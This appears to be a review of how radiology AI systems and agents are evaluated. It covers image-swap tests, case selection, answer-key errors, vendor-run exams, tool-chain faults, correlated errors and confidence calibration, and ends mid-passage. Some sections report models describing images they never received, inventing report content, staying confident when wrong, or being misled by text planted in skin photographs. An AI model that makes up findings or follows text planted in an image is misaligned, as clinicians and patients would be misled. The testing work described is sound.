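On a subset of 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the right response in a clinic, but the scoring counts it as a failure.

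The answer options held much of the missing information. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. A radiologist writing a report has no list of options, so a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how a system would perform without one.

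### Swapping and hiding parts of the image

The result of a removal test depends on how a model responds without an image, so a cautious model can get a very different result from one that guesses. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested models with random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray. Three of the models answered No to every question they answered about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy matched the share of those questions whose correct answer was No. One of the three often declined to answer when shown the photograph, writing "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

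A better test keeps the question but substitutes another patient's scan. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with eight open-weight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether an X-ray from MIMIC-CXR showed a named finding. When a system answered such a question correctly, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient with the same status for that finding, and separately with one from a patient with the opposite status. A system that reads the finding from the X-ray should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

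Their main measure is the difference between the two rates of change:

$$\text{premium} = \text{changed after opposite-status swap} - \text{changed after same-status swap}$$

The score is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 percentage points, calculated on the substituted X-rays. A system that reads every X-ray correctly scores 100, and one that gives every X-ray the same answer scores zero.

Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, changed about 54% of its correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the opposite disease status, and 22% when the new image had the same status. The difference between these rates, called the premium, was about 31 points. The four systems that used the image had premiums between 23 and 42 points. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered Yes to every question, so its premium was zero. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 15% of its answers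 after one kind of swap and 14% after the other, so it reacted to a new image but not to the disease in it.

Accuracy alone did not show these differences. A text-only version of MedGemma, which received no X-rays, scored 55.3% over all the questions, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered Yes.

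The images did help on questions that needed them. Lotfinia and colleagues scored those questions by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%. A plain image classifier with no language model did better than all the vision-language models, which gives some support to using agents that leave detection to specialised tools.

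Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. For the three vision-language models that used the image, this changed 17.5% to 33.5% of correct answers, depending on the model. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere changed about 10% to 15%. The marked region therefore mattered, but most correct answers did not change when it was covered.

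That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because two radiologists who read similarly covered X-rays changed only 38% and 13% of their correct answers. Signs of a disease often extend beyond the marked box. Two radiologists who rated 120 of the boxes also judged only 58 and 47 accurate.

The swap is the more practical test for a hospital because it requires only scans with known diagnoses, and nobody has to draw boxes on them. When testing an agent, the tester has to give the new scan to every tool as well as to the language model, and clear any measurements stored from the original. Otherwise the agent may answer from the first patient's data. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on 40 NEJM questions, choosing new images that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though they note that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

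Some questions that require the image can be answered from only a little of the information in it. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 2,100 chest X-rays. Most did adequately when asked whether an abnormality was present, but accuracy fell steeply on questions about its outline, location or severity. Models trained for medicine did almost no better than general ones. According to the paper, ChestAgentBench and ReXVQA mainly test whether something is present, with only some questions about its attributes, which a draft report also has to get right.

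### Which cases, and how many

A benchmark score also depends on which patients the benchmark includes. Lotfinia and colleagues had radiologists answer some of the same questions as the models. On 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the models scored between 50% and 73%. On a different set of 80 X-rays, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answers Yes.

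The difficulty of the cases matters as much as the balance of healthy and diseased patients. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) set out to build a hard test. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each case had to be complex but have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, without other kinds of scan.

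Each reader named the single most specific diagnosis and got half marks for a partly correct one. Four radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. These scores do not give error rates for ordinary practice, because examiners picked the diagnoses for their difficulty and most patients do not have such a diagnosis. The selection also left out cases that occur in ordinary practice, such as ambiguous ones and those where the patient's history decides the answer.

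Two months later, the same group tested a new model on the same privately held cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, report a score of 51%. The title rests on 25.5 marks against the trainees' 22.5, a difference of three cases. The 95% margin of error for 51% of 50 cases is roughly

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{50}} = 0.139,$$

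or 14 points either way. The model's accuracy on a large supply of similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 65%, a range that includes the trainees' 45%. Half marks make the true margin slightly smaller, and a case-by-case comparison might narrow it further because the model and the trainees faced the same 50 images. But a lead of three marks is weak evidence that the model is better than a trainee.

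The gap to the radiologists is much more certain, since even 65% is well short of 83%. The improvement over GPT-5 is also much more certain, because the two models differ by 21 points and the margin for a difference between two such scores is about 19.

The same model's score also varies from run to run. In three runs through the developer's programming interface, with more computing effort, Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50, an average of 57%. More runs would average out this variation, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. The test would need about 380 cases to reduce the margin of error to five points. The group's successor test, RadLE 2.0, has 200. The Decoder reports that radiologists again scored higher than the best of 16 models.

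Newer models have also done badly on cases selected to be hard. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on 32 patient cases, mostly orthopaedic. Each case contained something that experienced doctors expected to mislead a model, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five cases, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5 passed seven each. The 95% interval for seven out of 32 runs from 11% to 39%, and Sharma and colleagues say the sample cannot be used to rank the systems. No doctors took the test, so the study does not show how a good clinician would have scored.

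ClinEdge also shows that whether a system passes can depend on whether the question offers answer options. Six of its scenarios appear in both forms. Across seven systems, that gives 42 comparisons, and in 16 of them the same system passed one version and failed the other. For one patient with a worn cervical spine, only one system passed the multiple-choice version, but all seven passed the open one.

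### Errors in the answer key

Every score assumes that the answer key is right. Suppose the key for a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong for 10% of patients, and a system is right for 95% of them, with errors unrelated to those in the key. The system agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

Suppose a benchmark's answer key is right for 90% of patients, and a system that reports whether a finding is present is right for 95%. If their errors are independent, the system's measured accuracy is 86%, nine points too low. Errors in the key can also inflate a score. A system that matched the key exactly, mistakes included, would score 100% while being right for only 90% of patients. This is a real risk when the training data and the key both come from the same hospital's reports, as they do for many models trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR.

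Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, were able to examine how much the answer key affected models' scores. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 admissions to a large public hospital in Johannesburg and agreed on a diagnosis for each. Ten models diagnosed the same patients from the notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Three language models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the specialists' diagnoses.

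The researchers took the 20 cases where the models disagreed most with the specialists and gave them to the hospital study's most senior doctors. When scored against the senior doctors' diagnoses, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29 and the original specialists averaged 2.57. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists, though only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did so by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore probably errors by the specialists.

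Some shift was almost certain, because the specialists were right by definition under the original key and any new diagnosis could only lower their score. The senior doctors also saw both sides' diagnoses before deciding, which may have swayed them. The 20 cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the specialists were wrong about the other 280. The result does support checking the key before counting a disputed answer against a model.

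The study is also weak evidence of how well the models read scans, because they had the radiologists' written reports. Bassett and colleagues discovered by accident how much these reports helped, because in their first runs the reports were images too small to read. When they supplied legible ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, and most of the other models also improved.

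### Who ran the test

Harrison.ai sells radiology software and has developed a model that drafts X-ray reports. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested the model on imitations of the FRCR, the examination that UK radiologists take to qualify. The real papers are not public, so the company assembled its own, following the published guidelines and using images from outside the model's training data.

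One mock exam consisted of 16 papers, each with 25 abnormal X-rays. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 8 papers, and Harrison.Rad 1.5+, an agent version that can call other models, passed 10. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none.

The company made most of the choices behind this result. It selected the X-rays, estimated the pass marks, and used a language model to mark the answers. It ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer (roughly 75 words), while the company's own model could use 300. These settings may have lowered the competitors' scores on a test that asks for a description of the findings.

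Not every choice favoured the company. Its own radiologists spot-checked the pass marks and would have set them lower, at about 50%. GPT-5.4's average score of 44.6 out of 125 would still have been too low to pass.

Counting passes makes the gap look wider than other measures do. On 13,390 multiple-choice diagnosis questions in the same report, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 82.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on questions about left and right.

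The agent version's results also depended on the case mix. It passed 15.7% of 70 older-style exam papers, in which about half the X-rays are normal, while the plain model passed 24.3%. Mall and colleagues attribute the agent version's lower pass rate to its more detailed answers, which lose marks when an X-ray is normal. A buyer who saw only the results on all-abnormal papers would conclude that the agent version was the better product, and could then deploy it in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

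Outside evaluations are stronger evidence. Mall and colleagues cite one by Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, and the American College of Radiology. Doctors in that evaluation found reports by the earlier Harrison.Rad 1 acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. Mall and colleagues also cite a study with readers from three hospitals, which found invented content at a rate of 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1 and 53.8% for MedRAX. A radiologist could not have predicted this from MedRAX's score on ChestAgentBench.

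Academic testers can also have a financial interest in the results. Sharma and colleagues disclose that they may sell evaluations on the 28 ClinEdge cases they have kept private, and a test that leading models fail is easier to sell. They have also saved a link to every conversation, so buyers and others can check the grading instead of relying on the testers' good intentions.

### Three claims that a score may support

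People use benchmark scores to claim that one system is better than another, that a system will reach a certain accuracy in a particular clinic, or that patients will benefit from it. Each claim requires evidence beyond the score.

Ranking systems is the least demanding use of a benchmark score. It requires that the questions test the relevant skill, that every system runs under comparable settings, and that the difference is larger than chance would produce. The strongest defence of benchmarks is that even a flawed test can track progress if its flaws stay the same while the models change. Gu and colleagues, among the harshest critics of medical benchmarks, removed the shortcuts and found that newer models still did better, although the gains were modest. Gemini 3 Pro kept first place after B-Clean, and its improvement on the 50 RadLE cases is hard to attribute to memorised answers because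 the cases are private.

A benchmark that overstates every model's accuracy by a similar amount can still show whether models are improving, but not how accurate they are. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high will correctly show that a patient's fever is rising, but nobody should use it to decide whether the patient has a fever. Even comparisons between models are less reliable on public benchmarks, because a newer model may have seen more of the questions during training.

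Predicting a system's accuracy in a given clinic from a benchmark score requires assuming that the test patients resemble the clinic's patients and that the system will receive the same kind of images and records. A difference in case mix alone can change accuracy. In the 200-case comparison by Lotfinia and colleagues, the systems that used the image answered Yes for 40% to 49% of the patients without the finding. A system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 55%, which fits those results, would be 72.5% accurate on a test where half the patients have the finding, and less accurate where fewer do.

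In a clinic where 5% of patients have the finding, the system's accuracy falls to about 57% and its positive predictive value falls from 67% to under 10%, even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those may change too if the clinic's patients are sicker or its scanner is older. A hospital can measure how well the system performs on its own patients by running it on a few hundred consecutive cases and comparing the results with a sound reference standard.

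A high benchmark score is not enough to show that a system benefits patients. Doctors must also notice and act on its correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones, and the resulting changes in treatment must help patients enough to outweigh the harm from false alarms. A highly accurate system could still make no difference if, for example, it finds only what the radiologist would have found anyway. Stored images can't test these conditions, so some researchers run trials that track patient outcomes.

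## Testing the chain of tools for errors that spread or go unnoticed

A hospital cannot tell from an agent's overall score which part of the agent to fix. When an agent misses a lung nodule, the detector may have failed to find it, or the language model may have called the wrong tool or left a correct finding out of the report. Testers can separate these faults by controlling what one part of the agent receives and checking what the other parts do with it.

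### Supplying perfect findings

*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on ten general-purpose vision-language models. Each model operated a working radiology viewer, the program radiologists use to scroll through scans. The model had tools to change the slice, adjust the contrast, draw outlines and submit reports, among other tasks.

Two types of task come in paired versions. In the real version of the outlining task, the agent has to outline a lung nodule on a chest CT. In the version with perfect findings, a simulated detector returns the outline that radiologists agreed on, and the agent only has to copy it onto the right slice. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent's outline overlaps the radiologists'.

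The reporting task uses breast MRI and has the same two versions. The agent fills in a short form with the affected side, the number of lesions and the BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a breast finding is.

| Model | Outlining, perfect findings | Outlining, real images | Breast report, perfect findings | Breast report, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
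| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Across all ten models, outlining scores ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 with perfect findings and from 0.00 to 0.25 on real images. The models still operated the viewer competently on the real images. Their execution score, which depends mainly on whether tool calls succeed, never fell below 0.89, so their performance was limited by how well they saw the images rather than by how well they used the tools.

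Overlap is a harsh measure for small targets. The median nodule in the single-slice tasks covered 120 pixels, about the area of a circle with a six-pixel radius, so a circle of the same size centered 13 pixels away would score zero. But even when the task named the slice, the models missed by much more, with median distances between outline and nodule ranging from 34 to 135 pixels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew a circle with a radius of exactly 12 pixels in 67% of these tasks, which suggests it was guessing rather than tracing the nodule.

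Scores on the breast reports overstate how well the models read images, because a model can gain points by guessing common values. That kind of guessing doesn't help in another task, where the agent compares two chest CTs of the same patient and marks a lesion that has appeared since the first scan. No model scored above 0.02 on this task, and when there was a single new lesion, the median answer was 13 to 18 centimetres away from it.

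The tests with perfect findings also exposed faults unrelated to seeing. Gemini 3 Pro queried the simulated breast detector every time but never submitted a report in 42% of the tasks. Gemma 4 changed the outline it received in 44% of the single-slice tasks. Kimi K2.5 changed the quadrant, the quarter of the breast that contains the lesion, in 62% of its reports. It still scored 0.94, because the quadrant carries only a tenth of the marks:

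$$1 - 0.62 \times 0.10 = 0.94$$

A doctor planning a biopsy would not consider that a 6% error, so testers should count how often the agent passes on each finding unchanged, as well as averaging the scores.

A test that gives an agent only correct findings cannot show how it handles a wrong one. An agent that faithfully copies every outline will also copy false ones. Maksudov and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture errors that build up from one stage to the next. The results still strengthen the case for giving detection to a specialised tool, provided that someone has tested it.

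### What goes wrong around a tool call

Reading the traces of failed cases gives a finer breakdown of the errors. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDVISTAGYM*, built a training environment with 15 tools for medical images, including programs that enlarge, segment and classify them. They examined samples of 100 wrong answers by GPT-5 and by InternVL3-8B, a much smaller open model, before training either to use the tools. The table gives the share of wrong answers with each fault, and one answer can have several.

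| Fault | GPT-5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Wrong name for an input | 0% | 16.1% |
| Input in an invalid format | 19.2% | 21.0% |
| Valid input with the wrong content, such as an irrelevant region | 22.1% | 56.7% |
| Malformed or misread tool output | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Correct call followed by wrong reasoning | 11.6% | 73.8% |

The software around the model can reject a malformed call and log an error, but it cannot easily detect a well-formed request to segment the wrong organ, or a wrong conclusion that the model drew from a correct result. Faults of this kind, which log no error, were the most common ones in InternVL3-8B, so a tester who counted only failed calls would have missed them.

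Tools can also make a model worse if it hasn't been trained to use them. Lu and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B's average accuracy over six sets of medical image questions was 54.7% without tools and 38.9% with them. GPT-5's fell from 67.2% to 64.1% when it called the tools directly, but rose to 71.6% inside the training environment, which structures each call and returns the result before the next step. So the same tools can raise or lower the same model's accuracy depending on the harness, the software that carries out the calls.

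Training changed the result for the smaller model. Lu and colleagues first trained it to imitate successful tool use, then applied GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that several of the chest X-ray agents also use. They rewarded tool use only when the answer was right. The trained agent scored 63.1%, compared with 52.7% for a version that had reinforcement learning but no tools. The share of its tool calls with both the correct format and the correct tool rose from 24% to 99%.

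An agent can call the right tools, get correct outputs and still give the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the trained agent segmented a fracture on a wrist X-ray, sharpened the image and located the break correctly. It then diagnosed a Jones fracture, which is a break in the foot, instead of a Smith fracture, which is a break in the forearm bone near the wrist. A better detector would not have prevented this mistake, because the agent lacked the medical knowledge to name what it had found.

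### Choosing between tools that disagree

Two tools that do the same job will sometimes give different answers about the same X-ray. An agent can follow whichever tool is better on average, or it can try to work out which one is right this time. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, define the most that the second approach could gain:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{single}} - R_{\text{ideal}}$$

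$R_{\text{single}}$ is the average error of the best single tool. $R_{\text{ideal}}$ is the average error of an ideal chooser, which makes the best possible use of the image, the question and all the tool outputs in each case. If the tools fail on different patients, the gap $\Delta$ between them can be large even when no tool is very good.

Results in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) allow a rough estimate of the gap for one pair of tools. The paper's agent, TEA-CXA, consults two vision-language models, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, on 618 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Alone, Lingshu answered 434 correctly (70.2%) and MedGemma 412 (66.7%). The paper's percentages for conflicts imply that on 174 questions the tools gave different answers and one of them was right.

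Where the tools agree, they are right or wrong together, so Lingshu's lead of 22 must come from those 174 questions. It was therefore right on 98 of them and MedGemma on 76. A chooser that always picked the right tool would add MedGemma's 76 to Lingshu's 434:

$$\frac{434 + 76}{618} = 82.5\%$$

The gap is thus about 12 points. This estimate assumes that the tools answer the agent as they answer when tested alone.

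It also overstates what training could achieve, because this chooser is given the answer in advance. Suppose two tools answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin toss. Each is right half the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time, but no agent could learn which one to trust. With six such tools, at least one would be right more than 98% of the time. A large gap of this kind is a reason to look for differences between tools, but only a test on new cases can show that an agent has learned them.

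TEA-CXA gradually learns by trial which tool to rely on for which kind of question. Its language model is instructed to treat each tool as possibly right and, during training, to pick one at random when they conflict. Training uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and small bonuses for following the required format.

After training, the agent picked the right tool in 111 of the 174 conflicts (63.8%). Without training, the same model picked the right tool in 94, fewer than the 98 it would have got right by always choosing Lingshu. Huai and colleagues describe a conflict in which the untrained agent chose Lingshu's answer over MedGemma's brief but correct one, probably because Lingshu's came with a longer explanation.

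TEA-CXA's overall accuracy was 73.8%, which closed a little under a third of the gap. The benefit varied across the three groups of questions. In the largest group, TEA-CXA chose correctly in 56.3% of conflicts, compared with 55.5% for an untrained agent that used MedRAX's method with the same model and tools. Huai and colleagues trained and tested the agent on different parts of the same benchmark, so there is no evidence yet that what it learned about the tools holds at another hospital.

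Gan and colleagues did test this. Their agent has six tools that judge whether a chest X-ray shows a named disease, and it combines their outputs into one probability. They trained it with GRPO on two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, using the reward

$$R = 1 - (\hat{p} - y)^2 + R_{\text{override}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the agent's probability and $y$ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. $R_{\text{override}}$ is 0.1 if the agent is right when most of the tools it called are wrong, and minus 0.1 if it is wrong when most are right. $R_{\text{format}}$ adds 0.1 for a well-formed answer.

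Suppose a patient has pneumonia and four of the six tools miss it. If the agent follows those four and answers 0.2, it scores 0.36 on the squared term. If it follows the other two and answers 0.8, it scores 0.96, plus the 0.1 bonus for overruling the majority. If the agent overrules the four tools when they are right, it loses 0.1.

Training also favors cases on which the six tools split evenly, because the choice of tool matters most in those cases. Cases that all six get right or all six get wrong provide no information about which tool to believe. When Gan and colleagues sampled cases without regard to disagreement, the average F1 score over three test sets fell from 55.8 to 51.3 out of 100.

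The table gives accuracy on one of the training sources and on four outside collections.

| Method | CheXpert (training source) | ChestX-ray14 | VinDr-CXR | NIH-Google | RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent alone | 78.6% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 74.6% | 49.2% |
| CheXzero alone | 76.3% | 60.3% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Best tool for each disease | 80.1% | 61.7% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 49.2% |
| Majority vote, ties count as No | 76.6% | 60.8% | 93.4% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
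| Trained agent | 85.9% | 66.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 77.2% |

CheXagent was the best single tool on both training sources but the worst on two of the outside collections. The rule of trusting the best tool for each disease had the same weakness. On the RSNA collection, which tests for pneumonia, the rule scored the same as CheXagent and 25 points below a simple vote. A hospital could make the same mistake if it ranks its tools on patients from elsewhere.

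The trained agent beat both the vote and the individual tools on all four outside collections, with an average accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 77.9% for the vote. On VinDr-CXR the two had almost the same accuracy, but the agent's F1 score was 48 and the vote's was 41, so the agent handled the rarer positive findings better. The agent's training did carry over to the outside collections, but its advantage over the vote, which needs no training, was modest.

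The agent is still far from reliable on some collections. Its F1 score on ChestX-ray14 was only 30, though some of the errors may be in that collection's labels, which software extracted from written reports. On NIH-Google, where radiologists had settled the labels, the F1 score was 68.

Adding tools after the third brought little benefit. Across three test sets, average accuracy was 71.2% when the agent could call two tools, 77.6% with three and 77.8% with all six. The F1 score rose a little more, from 54.3 with three tools to 55.8 with six. A buyer can reasonably ask whether the last three tools are worth the extra testing they require.

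### Whether one component can check another

Developers often present the use of several components as a safeguard. If a classifier and a language model give different answers about the same image, the software can send the case to a doctor. This works less well if the components tend to make mistakes on the same patients.

Suppose two components answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, and each is wrong for 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of patients. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share is

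$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9,$$

which comes to 5.5% when $\rho$ is 0.5.

| Errors | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | Cases with an error that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 180 | 10 | 180 of 190, or 95% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 855 | 90 | 55 | 90 of 145, or 62% |

When their errors are correlated, the two components disagree less often, so the system looks more consistent and sends fewer cases to doctors. But the number of hidden errors rises from 10 to 55, even though neither component has become less accurate. When the components agree, they are wrong in 1.2% of cases if their errors are independent and in 6.0% if the correlation is 0.5.

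In engineering, a common-mode failure is a single fault that makes several components wrong together. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in an agent that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or not cancer. A search tool finds the five most similar photographs in a labelled collection and takes the majority label as its answer. A vision-language model then gives its own answer based on the photograph and the search results.

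In a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers must be the same answer. Comparing the answers therefore cannot catch a case in which both are wrong, and the most that disagreement can catch is

$$R^{*} = \frac{\text{share of cases with exactly one wrong answer}}{\text{share of cases with at least one wrong answer}}.$$

The 95% and 62% in the table are values of $R^{*}$. The limit does not apply if the components name specific diagnoses, because two wrong answers can then differ. It also does not rule out checks that use other information, such as image quality.

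Paul and colleagues ran the agent with two tool orders. In one, the search tool received the whole photograph. In the other, a segmentation tool first cropped the photograph to the lesion, and the search tool received the crop. They used 344 test photographs from 206 patients and averaged the results for two vision-language models, each with seven billion parameters. On clean photographs, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 76.6% with the whole photograph and 77.2% with the crop, too small a difference to favor either order on a benchmark of clean images.

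When the image contained misleading text, both components were wrong in 35% of all cases with the whole photograph. This was 43% of the cases with an error, so disagreement between the components could expose at most 57% of these. With the crop, both were wrong in 55% of all cases and 71% of the cases with an error, so the limit fell to 29%. In the cropped order, the text misled the search tool more often, and its results then supported the language model's mistake.

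The two components' errors were linked partly because the language model read the search results. When Paul and colleagues withheld those results, the share of cases that both components got wrong fell from 55% to 38% with the crop and from 35% to 28% with the whole photograph. The remaining shared errors are consistent with both components using the same flawed image. A second test, on 309 photographs from a hospital in Argentina, found a similar difference between the two orders, 18 percentage points compared with 20 in the first test.

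The agent also did worse than the language model working alone. Paul and colleagues counted wrong answers that were stable, meaning that the model repeated them in at least four of five runs. The text raised the rate of stable wrong answers from 6% to 29% for the model alone and from 5% to 44% for the agent with cropping. The ratio of the two increases is

$$\frac{0.44 - 0.05}{0.29 - 0.06} = 1.70,$$

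so the added tools made the increase 70% larger. With the whole photograph the ratio was 1.43. Stated confidence stayed high as accuracy fell, so calibration error rose sharply.

By contrast, ordinary blur and compression showed no clear amplification. The ratio was 1.17 for both tool orders, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.5, which is wide enough to include a substantial increase. The result is still somewhat reassuring for hospitals, because blurred images are more common than images containing misleading text. The study covers only skin photographs and fairly small models, so the percentages may not hold for CT scans or stronger models.

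Paul and colleagues also tried a safeguard that flagged cases in which the components disagreed or the image had unusual statistics. For flagged cases, it reran the language model without the search results and withheld the answer if the rerun was unstable. With the whole photograph, stable wrong answers fell from 38% to 16% of the answers given, and the agent still answered 82% of cases. With the crop, stable wrong answers fell only from 44% to 40%, because the safeguard flagged just 11% of the cases in which both components were wrong.

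A program that only looks for text in images did much better, flagging 87% of those same cases with a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean images. It receives the same photograph as the other components but does not interpret the lesion, so the text that misleads them triggers an alarm instead. It would be useless against a different fault. The result suggests choosing a second check that fails differently from the other components, even if it is a much simpler program.

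Some of the chest imaging agents have this kind of coupling. RadAgent, for example, uses CT-Chat both to draft a report and to check it. The same problem arises whenever several components share a source. If a guideline database or a patient's record becomes corrupted, the components that read it can agree with each other even though the information is wrong.

### Agreement among models that share evidence

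A hospital might instead ask several language models the same question and trust the majority answer. If the models all receive the same retrieved text, though, their errors may become correlated. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 models and 169 multiple-choice radiology questions that contained no images. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with a report, shared by all the models, that an agent had compiled from a radiology reference source.

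| | Question alone | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Typical share of models choosing the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was right | 153 of 169 | 149 of 169 |

The report helped the average model, and the weaker models gained most, with Ministral-8B improving from 54% to 76%. The majority vote did not improve, though its drop from 153 to 149 is small enough to be chance. The safest reading is that the models agreed much more but were not right more often as a group. They had lost some of the variety that lets a majority vote correct individual models' errors.

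The models moved toward agreement on the right answer for 95 questions and on a wrong answer for 11. On a few questions, the share of models with the right answer fell sharply, by as much as 79 percentage points. An agent that looks up a guideline could fail in the same way if the retrieved passage is misleading, and having more models read it would not reveal the error.

With the shared report, the models still agreed more when the majority was right (typically 97%) than when it was wrong (59%). A split vote is therefore a good reason to send a case to a doctor, but a near-unanimous vote is weaker assurance that the answer is right. On three questions, at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right. Without the report, this happened on one question. Farajiamiri and colleagues also found that longer answers were no more likely to be correct, so a reader cannot use length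 to settle a disagreement.

### A short test plan

A hospital can apply these methods to a few hundred of its own cases if it has a sound reference standard for each one and can intercept the tool outputs. Testers should first run the unaltered agent and save its traces as a baseline for the tests that follow.

1. Supply perfect tool outputs. Replace each output with the correct finding and rerun the later steps. Any remaining errors come from how the language model handles findings, and a better detector will not fix them. Count separately how often the final report changes the side, size or location of a finding, and how often the agent produces no report.

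2. Remove each tool in turn, and then remove all of them. If accuracy stays the same without a tool, the tool may not be worth its cost and the extra ways in which it can fail. If accuracy rises, the tool is misleading the agent. Check also whether the agent reports that a measurement is missing or makes one up.

3. Make the tools disagree. Replace one tool's output with a plausible wrong answer and leave the others correct, then repeat with a different tool. Record how often the agent follows the correct output, and compare that with a majority vote and with always trusting the tool that does best on the hospital's own patients. The report should tell the doctor about the conflict even when the agent resolves it correctly.

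4. Degrade the image. Blur it, compress it or add the kind of noise that the hospital's older scanners produce, and send the same degraded image to every component. Include a failed upload, since some models will describe an image they never received. Compare the agent with its language model working alone, and count the cases in which two components are wrong together. If the order of the tools can vary, test each order.

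In the first and fourth tests, it helps to compare each patient's altered run with the same patient's unaltered run. The average change can hide results that changed in opposite directions, and the individual traces show where each run went wrong.

Testers can estimate the share of errors that disagreement exposes only from cases that contain an error, so a precise estimate requires many patients. With 500 patients and the correlated components in the example above, about 72 cases would contain an error. An estimate of 62% would then have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The hospital would need about 2,000 patients to halve that margin.

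## Measuring confidence and deciding when the agent should defer to a person

Comparing two components will not reveal a mistake that both make. A hospital can also have the agent rate its confidence in each answer and send the case to a radiologist when that rating is low. This helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, and on medical images it often is not. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models reading brain MRI in which the average confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model's average confidence was 9.81 out of 10 when it was right and 10.00 when it was wrong.

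### Calibration and ranking

An agent is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Suppose an agent answers 100 cases and uses three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right answers | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
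| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

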